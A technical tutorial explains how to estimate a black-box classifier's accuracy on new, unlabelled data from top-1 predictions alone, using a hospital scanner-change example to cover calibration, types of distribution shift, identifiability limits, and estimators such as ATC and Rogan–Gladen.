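# Estimating a black-box model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data from its top-1 predictions alone

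## The problem, and why every estimate rests on an assumption

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a classifier is right on data without known correct answers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns to the right class. People usually measure accuracy by running the classifier on inputs whose true classes are known and counting the correct predictions. The result holds for further data of the same kind but may not hold for data from another place, year or machine.

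The source data are the labelled data used to train or validate the model, and the target data are the new, unlabelled data. A distribution shift is any difference between the processes that produced the two. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for this task, defines the goal as producing either a number close to the true accuracy on the target data or at least a score that rises and falls with it.

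The task is harder when the classifier is a black-box model, which a customer can query but whose weights, training data and internal values are hidden. Many such models return only a top-1 prediction (also called a hard label), which is the single class the model ranks highest, without a score.

Take a hospital that buys a detector for some disease. For each scan the detector returns "positive" or "negative" and nothing else. The hospital first tried it on 1,000 source scans from its existing scanner, half of them from patients who had the disease, and 900 of the answers were correct. The errors fell unevenly:

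| Source scans | Returned "positive" | Returned "negative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| No disease | 75 | 425 | 500 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The detector returned "positive" for 95% of the diseased patients (its sensitivity) and "negative" for 85% of the healthy ones (its specificity). The hospital has since installed a new scanner. Of the 5,000 scans the detector has processed from it, it labelled 2,750 "positive" and 2,250 "negative". Nobody has checked the diagnoses, so we have to estimate how many of the 5,000 answers are right.

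Real detectors do behave differently on different machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three devices. The algorithm scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and they flagged everything at 23 or above. On the Siemens device this flagged 23.5% of mammograms and caught 90.5% of the cancers; on the Philips device it flagged 5.0% and caught 65.7%. Judged by accuracy alone, the algorithm would have looked better on the Philips device. Only 35 of the 5,764 women screened on that device had cancer, so the algorithm's accuracy there works out at about 95%, against 77% on the Siemens device. When one class is rare, even a good estimate of accuracy can fail to show how many of the rare cases a model misses.

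*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in British breast screening, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. When the researchers ran the system live in 2023 with a threshold chosen on data from 2016, it recalled more than 11% of women at both services, above the intended rate, and they had to reset the threshold. Yet the system still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, with an area under the curve (the chance that a random cancer scores higher than a random healthy case) of 0.98 in both periods. So labels can go wrong while the scores behind them still rank cases well, and a customer who receives only labels cannot check the scores.

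### Softmax probabilities, confidence and calibration

Inside a typical neural classifier, each class j receives a raw number zⱼ. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_c)), for c classes.

These are the softmax probabilities. The model returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. If the hospital's detector computes 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the softmax probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, so it returns "positive" with a confidence of about 0.88.

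A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success, so that 88% of the predictions made at 0.88 confidence are correct. If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and no labels would be needed. Modern networks tend to be overconfident (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*), so their average confidence overestimates their accuracy. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every zⱼ by a constant T, chosen on labelled data so that the probabilities fit the outcomes. With T = 2, the detector's 0.88 becomes 0.73, and the predicted label stays the same.

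The labelled data come from the source, so calibrating the model's confidences on them may not make those confidences accurate on shifted data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, measured the gap between average confidence and true accuracy on shifted data. For satellite photographs from other years and regions, it was 33.5 percentage points before temperature scaling and 12.8 after. For one set of images containing subgroups absent from training, it was 44.0 before and 26.3 after. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared many calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner. They found that methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the source. The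 hospital is worse off without the confidences, but seeing them would not guarantee an accurate estimate.

### Kinds of shift

Each input x has a true class y. The source data follow a joint distribution pₛ(x, y), and the target data follow another, pₜ(x, y). The two distributions can differ in three ways.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but the relation between input and class stays the same, so pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x). The hospital might start to see older patients, whose scans generally look different, but a given scan would indicate the same chance of disease as before.

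In a label shift, only the class proportions change. There may be more or fewer diseased patients, but the scans within each class look the same as before: pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y) and pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y). Medical writers call this a prevalence shift. It is enough to change accuracy, a point that *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes about several common measures. If one patient in ten has the disease instead of one in two, the hospital's detector is right on 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 85% = 86% of scans, down from 90%, even though its accuracy within each class is unchanged.

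The third kind is concept shift, in which pₜ(y | x) differs from pₛ(y | x), so the same input now has different label probabilities. For example, doctors may have redefined the disease, or the new scanner may produce specks in healthy tissue that look exactly like lesions did on the old one.

The hospital cannot tell which of these shifts it has just from knowing that the scanner changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners as a standard cause of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies scanner changes as "acquisition shift", a change in how a patient's anatomy turns into an image, and separates this from changes in prevalence, in the patient population and in how experts annotate. The two descriptions are compatible only if a given image implies the same chance of disease on both machines. That may well be true for a slight change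 of contrast, but it is not true for the specks.

### Three aims, and how to score an estimator

People want different things from these methods, and a method may serve one purpose and fail at another.

The hospital wants an accuracy estimate, such as 84%, that is close enough to the truth to act on. Someone choosing between five detectors needs only a ranking. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks candidate models for a new image collection without using any labels from it. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models correctly, but its estimates would be useless to the hospital.

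A third group wants an alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, require the alarm to sound when the data have shifted and the model does worse, but to stay silent when the shift does no harm. Staying silent is the difficult part, since almost any new scanner changes the images in some detectable way. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the task as a statistical test repeated over time, which limits the chance of a false alarm and aims to make the wait for a true one as short as possible. An alarm is less demanding than an estimate because it need only place accuracy above or below some threshold, but it depends on assumptions just as an estimate does. Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees only under conditions on the shift and on the true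 labelling.

Researchers score an estimator on many labelled target datasets, hiding the labels from the method and comparing its estimates with the true accuracies. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The other common score is R², the square of the correlation between the estimates and the true accuracies. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the estimates, plotted against the true accuracies, lie exactly on any sloping straight line.

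| Dataset | True accuracy | Estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 25 |

Here every estimate equals 50 plus half the true accuracy, so R² is 1, but the MAE is 15 points. The estimates are furthest off where the model is least accurate, which is where a hospital would most need the warning.

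A straight line is easy to correct once it is known, but finding it takes labelled target datasets. Garg and colleagues tried this correction with a method that uses the drop in average confidence, fitting the line on familiar subgroups of images and applying it to unfamiliar ones. The correction cut the MAE from 24.4 points to 13.3, but the error was still too large for most decisions because the two kinds of shift had different lines.

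R² can mislead about ranking too. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, a method reached an R² of 0.881 even though it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order. Its rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one, was −0.911. In another, a few very poor models widened the spread of the points and raised R² to 0.912, although the rank correlation was only 0.475. MAE can mislead when the test datasets have similar true accuracies. If these all lie between 88% and 92%, a method that always returns 90% has an MAE of at most two points, even though it ignores the data. For the hospital's purpose, MAE is still the score to look at first, provided that the datasets behind it vary in difficulty and some of them resemble the hospital's own.

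The accuracy of these estimates depends a good deal on how closely the new data resemble the labelled data. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Nine of the ten ranked the models well, with rank correlations above 0.7, on small photographs that had been digitally blurred or otherwise corrupted. Only two did so on tissue slides from different hospitals, and only one did on the hardest patient group in a collection of chest X-rays.

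### Why the data alone cannot give the answer

The same 5,000 new scans could occur in two hypothetical worlds that differ only in which patients are ill. The image files are identical in both, so the detector returns the same labels.

| Target scans | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned "positive", disease | 2,375 | 1,375 |
| Returned "positive", no disease | 375 | 1,375 |
| Returned "negative", no disease | 2,125 | 1,125 |
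| Returned "negative", disease | 125 | 1,125 |
| Patients with the disease | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Correct answers | 4,500 (90%) | 2,500 (50%) |

In World A, the new scanner renders lesions as the old one did. In World B, its software adds specks to healthy tissue and smooths away real lesions, so the marks the detector responds to are unrelated to disease and its predictions are no better than chance. The 1,000 source scans and their diagnoses are the same in both worlds. The number of patients with the disease is also the same, so even learning that number from another source would not tell the hospital which world it is in.

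Any procedure that uses the source data, the target scans and the returned labels must give the same estimate in both worlds, because its inputs are the same. An estimate of 90% is 40 points off in World B. An estimate of 70% is 20 points off in each world, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. Having five million scans instead of 5,000 would not help. Neither would adding a second detector or looking inside the first one, because every model computes the same outputs from the same files in both worlds. The problem therefore applies to models with visible internals as well as to black boxes.

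Garg and colleagues give the general result for an estimator that has the full source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the full distribution of target inputs pₜ(x), as if from unlimited data. Accuracy is identifiable if this information, together with any assumptions about the shift, allows only one value for it. They proved that, when the classifier can be any classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the same information and assumptions allow only one pₜ(y | x), the probability of each class given the input.

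If only one pₜ(y | x) is possible, it determines the chance that the classifier is wrong on each input. Averaging these chances over pₜ(x) gives the error without any labels.

For the other direction, suppose that two candidates p and p′ are both compatible with everything known but disagree on some inputs that really occur. With two classes, 0 and 1, consider a classifier that returns 0 wherever p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely. On every input where p and p′ disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong if p is the truth than if p′ is. Its two error rates therefore differ by the average of |p(1 | x) − p′(1 | x)| over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, which is greater than zero. So two different accuracies are compatible with everything known, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

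Finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier, because anyone who could identify the accuracy of every classifier would also know pₜ(y | x). The best classifier for the target data returns the most likely class under pₜ(y | x) for each input, so they would know that classifier too. Earlier work had already shown that source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to find the best classifier without further assumptions.

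The words "any classifier" matter because the proof builds a classifier to suit the two candidates, and for one particular model the disagreements might cancel out. If the hospital's two worlds had differed only in which patients the detector got wrong, with 500 errors in each, the accuracy would have been 90% in both. The proposition therefore shows that no method can be right for all models without an assumption strong enough to fix pₜ(y | x), though estimating the accuracy of some models might still be possible without one. The table above shows that the hospital's detector is not one of those models.

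Garg and colleagues draw the corollary that no single method works for every kind of shift. They illustrate it with two bell curves, but the hospital's figures can illustrate it too. For simplicity, suppose that scans are of only two kinds, those the detector flags and those it doesn't, and that it had flagged 1,150 of the 5,000 new ones.

Under covariate shift, a given kind of scan is as likely to show disease as it was in the source data. There, 475 of 550 flagged scans were diseased and 425 of 450 unflagged ones were healthy. Applied to the 1,150 flagged and 3,850 unflagged new scans, these rates give about 4,629 correct answers, or 92.6%. Under label shift, the detector instead keeps its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 85%. We would then expect 1,150 flags if 500 patients were ill (475 from the ill and 675 from the healthy), so the detector is right on 475 + 3,825 = 4,300 scans,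 or 86%.

Each calculation is correct for its own kind of shift. One gives an accuracy above the detector's old 90% and the other gives one below it, and the data fit both equally well. In general, the first calculation weights each source error by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) and the second by pₜ(y)/pₛ(y).

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) find the same barrier for classifiers that return several plausible classes at once and should include the true one at a set rate for every class. They also construct two target distributions with identical observable data but different correct settings. They point out that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of pₜ(x) but don't help identify which distribution produced the labels. Assuming covariate shift or label shift can restore a guarantee, because it rules out most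 of the distributions that would otherwise fit the observable data.

The hospital generally cannot test its assumption on the data it has. Theories of learning under shift usually include a term for how well one classifier could fit source and target labels together, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this term cannot generally be estimated without target labels. Support for the assumption has to come from other information, such as knowledge of how the scanner works or a few diagnoses that somebody pays for.

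### The assumptions in use

The methods that need only top-1 predictions get past World B by assuming that it, or something like it, does not happen. Five assumptions do most of the work:

- Only the class proportions have changed, so the source confusion matrix still holds and the counts of predicted classes reveal the new proportions.
- Different models err independently once the true class is given, so the rates at which they agree reveal how accurate each one is.
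- Agreement between models and accuracy follow the same trend from source to target, so a fall in the first measures the fall in the second.
- Stability tracks correctness: a label that survives small changes to the input, or a repeated question, is more likely to be right.
- Artificial shifts, such as added blur or noise, resemble the real one closely enough that a rule learned on them carries over.

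## Finding out what the model returns and which estimators that rules out

The hospital's choice among these assumptions depends on what outputs it can get from its detector. Most published estimators use the model's scores. A product that displays only labels may still supply scores through a setting, an export file or a request to the vendor, so the first practical step is to find out which outputs are available.

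### Levels of access

A user may have anything from the whole model down to a bare label:

- Weights and gradients. The user holds the model itself and can calculate gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a given weight changed slightly.
- Logits, the raw class numbers zⱼ that go into the softmax function.
- All the softmax probabilities, one for each class.
- The top few classes with their scores.
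- The top-1 prediction with its confidence.
- The top-1 prediction alone.

A user can compute each item from the one above it, but usually not from the one below. For instance, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10, so a user who sees only the probabilities can't tell which pair the model computed.

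Returning only a few of the probabilities often loses little information. With two classes, the confidence determines the other probability, so the hospital could recover both of its detector's probabilities from one number per scan. With more classes, the top few scores can preserve most of the information. Suppose a four-class model returns 0.70 and 0.20 for its two leading classes. Depending on how the other two share the remaining 0.10, the entropy of the four probabilities (−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, a measure of how evenly they are spread) lies between 0.80 and 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1.39. Reducing a confidence to a bare label loses much more, because a label of "positive" looks the same whether the detector computed 0.51 or 0.99.

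A model described as a "black box" may still return probabilities, so the term does not settle which level of output a user has. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "strict black-box setting" for adapting a model to new data, in which only the architecture, weights and training data are hidden and the user still receives the probabilities of all classes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for "any black-box probabilistic classifier", meaning one that returns probabilities. Garg and colleagues also describe their classifier as a black box, although their estimator needs its softmax output. A buyer who searches for black-box methods will therefore find many that don't work on labels alone, and has to check the inputs of each formula.

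### What services return

Image services often return more than their users keep. AWS's *Analyzing an image with a trained model* explains that Rekognition Custom Labels, an Amazon service that recognises classes the customer chooses, returns each label with a confidence between 0 and 100. By default the service omits any label whose confidence is below that label's threshold, but setting the MinConfidence parameter to 0 returns them all. If a hospital's software supplier built on such a service and passed on only the top label, changing a few lines of code could recover the scores. The hospital should then check whether the confidences for one image sum to 100, since some of the estimators below require that.

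Text models, by contrast, are returning less than they used to. Some return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the words they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns them only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", and requesting them at any other setting produces an error. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for a newer model, lists settings from "low" to "max" but not "none", so if the same rule still applies, that model returns no log-probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to print the log-probability of each chosen word and its leading alternatives. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return log-probabilities, although the older 2.5 Flash did. Even a single report is a reason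 to test the exact model version before planning around its scores.

Medical detectors may also compute a score before returning a label. The mammography algorithm that Blum and colleagues tested does this, then applies a threshold to the score to get the label. If the hospital's product hides its score but lets the user move such a threshold, the hospital can work out the score by running the same scan at several thresholds. The score is the highest threshold at which the detector still returns "positive". If each run halves the range of possible scores, seven runs locate a score on a 100-point scale to within a point. These runs take little computing time on the hospital's own computer, but they may be expensive on a service that charges for each call.

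### What each estimator needs

Of the methods here, the gradient-based one needs the most information from the model. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) give each target input a provisional label, which is the model's own prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold and a random class otherwise. They then calculate how far one step of training on these labels would move the weights of the model's last layer. A large movement is associated with low accuracy. For one input, the gradient for class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ) times the input's features, where pⱼ is the model's probability for class j, yⱼ is 1 for the provisional label and 0 for other classes, and the features are the inputs to the last layer. The user therefore needs the features as well as the probabilities, and few commercial services return features.

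Other methods, such as *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), need logits. ALSA places reference points, or anchors, among the logits of labelled source data. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction is correct, with less effect on logits farther away. ALSA learns the anchors' positions, strengths and reach from which source predictions were right, then estimates accuracy by averaging these chances over the target data. It uses logits because Liu and colleagues found that correct and incorrect predictions could differ in the offset shared by all of an input's logits, which softmax removes.

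*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve scores, two of which, average energy and MaNo, use logits. In its simplest form, average energy is the negative of log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the zⱼ are the logits, averaged over inputs. It is −2.13 for logits of 2 and 0, but −12.13 for logits of 12 and 10, although both pairs give the same probabilities. MaNo converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, using either softmax or a gentler function, and measures how concentrated those numbers are.

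Most of the other scores need the full set of probabilities. Some measure confidence (how certain the model is about individual inputs), others measure dispersity (how evenly its predictions cover the classes), and a few combine the two. One of these, confidence optimal transport, assigns a class to every target input, keeping the classes in fixed proportions, for example equal ones. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the total probability the model gave to the assigned classes. The estimated error rate is one minus the average of those probabilities.

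Newer work has not reduced these requirements. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which needs all the model's probabilities and also those of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data. FRAP rescales the foundation model's probabilities to resemble those of the model under test and mixes the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how well the tested model agrees with the mixture. Across 18 datasets, its average error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the next-best method. With a different foundation model, the average error rose to 7.32, an increase larger than FRAP's lead over the next-best method.

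The table orders the methods by the minimum output they need from the model under test. If a method produces only a score, the user has to convert it into an accuracy using labelled datasets that have shifted in a similar way.

| Estimator | Least the model must return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | Last-layer features and all probabilities | Score |
| ALSA | Logits | Accuracy |
| MaNo | Logits | Score |
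| Average energy | Logits | Score |
| FRAP | All probabilities, plus a foundation model's | Accuracy |
| Confidence optimal transport | All probabilities | Accuracy |
| Nuclear norm | All probabilities | Score |
| Average entropy | All probabilities | Score |
| Average thresholded confidence | Confidence of the top label | Accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | Confidence of the top label | Accuracy |
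| Average confidence | Confidence of the top label | Accuracy |
| Importance weighting on input features | Top label, on source data only | Accuracy |

Importance weighting is an exception the hospital could already use. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it, this is the covariate-shift calculation from the previous section, with weights based on each case's features. The evaluator needs to know only whether the detector was right on each source scan, but the features have to capture whatever has changed. Comparing the densities of whole images is hard, so in practice the evaluator would weight by a few recorded characteristics, such as the patient's age, and would miss any change they don't capture.

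### Average thresholded confidence, step by step

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Find a threshold t such that the share of source inputs with a confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Count the share of target inputs with a confidence above t. That share is the estimate of target accuracy.

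Suppose the hospital's vendor agreed to send confidences, and the hospital had ten source scans and ten scans from the new scanner. The detector classified nine of the ten source scans correctly.

| Scans | Confidences, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.88, 0.71 |
| New scanner | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.89, 0.84, 0.77, 0.72, 0.65, 0.60 |

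Source accuracy is 90%, so nine of the ten source confidences must be above the threshold. A threshold of 0.80 meets this condition. Six of the ten new confidences are above 0.80, so the ATC estimate of accuracy on the new scanner is 60%.

Two simpler methods give higher figures. Average confidence takes the mean of the new confidences, which is 83.0%. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy of 90%. Average confidence was 93.4% on the source data, so it fell by 10.4 points, and DoC estimates 90 − 10.4 = 79.6%.

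ATC needs only as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it, so the threshold need not separate right predictions from wrong ones. For example, the threshold would be the same if the detector's one mistake on the source scans had been the scan at 0.96 and the scan at 0.71 had been correct. ATC assumes that this balance also holds on the target data. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model with two features, one that truly indicates the class and one that only tends to accompany it, when the shift changes only how often the second does so. They also show that in the same model ATC overestimates accuracy if the first feature's range shrinks.

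Ten scans are far too few to determine a threshold precisely. Any value from 0.71 up to just below 0.88 gives 90% on the source scans, so the estimate for the new scanner could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. With 1,000 source scans, many more confidences would normally fall near the threshold, and the range would be much narrower.

Garg and colleagues compared the three methods on images and text. The figures below are mean absolute errors in percentage points, without temperature scaling. With more than two classes, temperature scaling requires the other probabilities, so a customer who receives only the top confidence can't apply it. The last column shows a variant of ATC that thresholds entropy and so needs every probability.

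| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, top confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of familiar objects (ImageNet) | 18.1 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| The same classes with artificial corruption | 24.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite photographs from other years and regions | 33.5 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Product reviews from Amazon | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
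| Object subgroups absent from training (Entity-30) | 44.0 | 36.8 | 17.8 | 15.6 |

On these datasets, the top confidence alone gives most of the improvement, and adding the remaining probabilities reduces the error by at most about two more points. ATC's errors are generally low, except on the unfamiliar subgroups. There the average error is nearly 18 points, which would be too large for the hospital, and supplying all the probabilities hardly helps.

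ATC has also done worse in other studies. On two sets of Amazon reviews, Liu and colleagues measured errors of 5.9 and 5.8 points for ATC, compared with 3.7 and 4.2 for average confidence and about one point for ALSA. Deng and colleagues found that ATC's quality depended on the model. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, its R² with true accuracy was 0.977 for a vision transformer and 0.409 for ConvNeXt. Its low errors in the table therefore don't guarantee a low error for a detector it hasn't been tested on.

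### Replacing the probabilities with labels

A user who has only labels can still compute these estimators by converting each label to a one-hot vector, which gives the returned class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. However, most of the estimators then produce the same result regardless of the data.

Every confidence is now 1, so average confidence estimates an accuracy of 100% for any model on any data. DoC subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. That fall is 1 − 1 = 0, so DoC returns the source accuracy unchanged. This result is the most likely to mislead, because the hospital would get a plausible 90% for its new scanner that was just the old scanner's figure. ATC's threshold can't be set, because 90% of the source confidences would have to lie above it, and when they all equal 1, the share above any threshold is either 100% or 0%.

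The entropy of a one-hot vector is zero, so average entropy is also constant. If one-hot vectors replace its normalised logits, MaNo always gives the number of classes to the power −¼, which is 0.71 for four classes. The gradient score would be zero even for a user who somehow had the features it needs, because the provisional label would always be the returned label, making pⱼ − yⱼ zero for every class.

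The nuclear norm does keep some information. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a single measure of confidence and dispersity. They stack the predicted probabilities for n target inputs into a matrix P, with one row per input and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. The norm is large when the predictions are confident and spread across many classes. To compare datasets of different sizes, they divide it by its largest possible value, √(min(n, k) · n).

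For one-hot rows, anyone can work out the singular values by hand. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PᵀP, the k-by-k matrix that PᵀP forms from the columns of P. Its entry for classes i and j counts the inputs that have a 1 in both columns. No input has two labels, so every entry off the diagonal is zero, and the diagonal entry for class j is nⱼ, the number of inputs that received label j. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. Hence

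nuclear norm = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_k.

For 100 inputs in four classes, the largest possible nuclear norm is √(4 × 100) = 20. If the model returned each label 25 times, the norm would be 4 × √25 = 20, or 1.00 after dividing by that maximum. If it returned one label 70 times and the others 10 times each, the norm would be √70 + 3 × √10 ≈ 17.85, or 0.89. The score now measures only how evenly the predictions are spread across the classes, and no longer reflects the model's confidence.

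Confidence optimal transport also reduces to a comparison of counts. The distance between the label the model returned and the label assigned to an input is 0 if they match and 1 otherwise, so the result is the share of labels that would have to change to reach the fixed proportions. With counts of 70/10/10/10 and equal fixed proportions, that share is 0.45.

| Estimator, with one-hot vectors for 100 inputs | Counts 25/25/25/25 | Counts 70/10/10/10 |
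|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 100% | 100% |
| Difference of confidences, source accuracy 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average thresholded confidence | No threshold exists | No threshold exists |
| Average entropy | 0 | 0 |
| MaNo | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient score | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm, normalised | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Confidence optimal transport, equal proportions | 0 | 0.45 |

The spread of predictions does not measure accuracy. A program that guesses at random among four classes will return each about equally often and score close to 1.00, although it is right only a quarter of the time, while a perfect classifier will score 0.89 if 70% of the inputs belong to one class. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the class counts. On the hospital's 1,000 source scans, the detector returned "positive" 550 times and "negative" 450 times, while the true classes were 500 and 500. Optimal transport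 with one-hot vectors would change 50 labels and estimate the error at 5%, when the real error was 10%, because the 25 missed cases offset 25 of the 75 false alarms.

The counts from the new scanner, 2,750 and 2,250, are in the same ratio as those from the source scans. The normalised nuclear norm is therefore about 0.999 for both, and it would be the same in World A and World B. The spread of predictions across classes can still be informative when a failing model puts most of its predictions in a few classes. Scores based on counts did well in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, mainly where the true classes were about equally common.

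FRAP would retain more, because the foundation model's probabilities still vary between inputs. With one-hot vectors from the tested model, FRAP's score for an input depends only on how confident the foundation model is and how much probability it gives to the returned label. The score therefore compares the tested model with a second model, and its reliability is limited by how well that second model performs the task.

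Deng and colleagues call access to all the softmax probabilities "a key practical constraint" of their framework, since many private or resource-limited deployments do not provide it, and they leave reliable methods for such black boxes to future work. One of their twelve scores needs only the predicted labels, whose counts it compares with a reference distribution. But like the nuclear norm, this score must still be converted into an accuracy.

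### When to ask for a confidence

The hospital should ask its vendor for a confidence score for each scan before trying methods that use only predicted labels. If the detector applies a threshold to an internal score, it already computes this number, and releasing it may only require changing the output file. With two classes, this number is equivalent to the full set of probabilities.

The vendor has to supply confidences for both the source scans and the new ones, from the same version of the model, because the hospital needs the source scans to set the threshold. The confidences also have to be fine-grained enough. If the product reports only "high", "medium" or "low", and 96% of the source scans come back "high", no cut-off will match an accuracy of 90%. ATC uses only the order of the confidences, so they don't have to be true probabilities, and any score will do if higher values go with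 more reliable predictions. A mammography score from 0 to 100 doesn't work as it stands, because a very low score is a confident "negative". The hospital would first have to convert it, for instance into the distance from the flagging threshold, measured separately on each side.

A vendor who refuses to release individual scores, perhaps to protect its training data, may still agree to release a count. The hospital sends the vendor the source scans and the detector's accuracy on them, and the vendor finds the threshold for which the share of source scans scoring above it equals that accuracy. The vendor then reports how many of the 5,000 new scans score above the threshold. If 4,100 do, the ATC estimate is 82%.

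Asking for confidences is most worthwhile when the new data are likely to lower the model's confidence, as blurred or noisy images often do, and when the subgroups were in the training data. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC with the top confidence had average errors of about 3 to 11 points on such data, and about 14 to 22 points when the subgroups were new. Asking for confidences is therefore less promising for a detector used on new kinds of patient or tissue. When Deng and colleagues used ATC to rank 45 models on tissue slides from a standard test of shift between hospitals, the rank correlation with true performance was only 0.11. The nuclear norm, which needs the probabilities of all classes, reached 0.77. Since a tumour classifier of this kind has only two classes, one confidence per slide is enough to compute the nuclear norm, so the hospital should compute it as well as ATC.

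Confidence scores won't reveal a World B, because they will be as high for the specks as they were for real lesions. Nearly all the new scores may then lie above the threshold, and ATC would estimate 90% accuracy for a detector that is right half the time. If the hospital has reason to fear such a fault, it should put its effort into getting some of the new scans diagnosed.

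## Estimating from the counts of predicted classes

If the vendor won't release confidences, the hospital can still count the detector's predictions, which on the new scanner were 2,750 "positive" and 2,250 "negative". These counts can change because more or fewer patients have the disease, or because the detector makes different mistakes. One method attributes any change entirely to the patients and another entirely to the detector, so the two can give quite different accuracies for the same counts.

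### Correcting the counts for known error rates

Under label shift, the detector's error rate within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves this for any fixed classifier. The hospital can therefore reuse the sensitivity and specificity it measured on the source scans.

Let a be the sensitivity, b the specificity, q the unknown share of target patients with the disease, and r the share of target scans the detector flags. Flagged scans come from diseased patients at rate a and from healthy ones at rate 1 − b, so

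r = a·q + (1 − b)(1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review its use in health surveys that rely on imperfect tests. For our purpose there is one more step, which is to average the accuracy within each class using the new proportions:

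accuracy = a·q + b·(1 − q).

The hospital's detector has a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, and it flagged 55% of the new scans. This gives q = 0.40 / 0.80 = 50% and an accuracy of 90%, the same as on the old scanner. If it had flagged only 23%, the formulas would have given an accuracy of 86%, as calculated earlier for label shift.

The estimated accuracy is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the specificity, so for this detector it always lies between 85% and 95%. The method therefore cannot reveal that the detector has broken down. In World B, where the detector is no better than chance, the estimate is still 90%. The method can correct for a changed population, but it assumes that nothing has gone wrong with the detector or the images.

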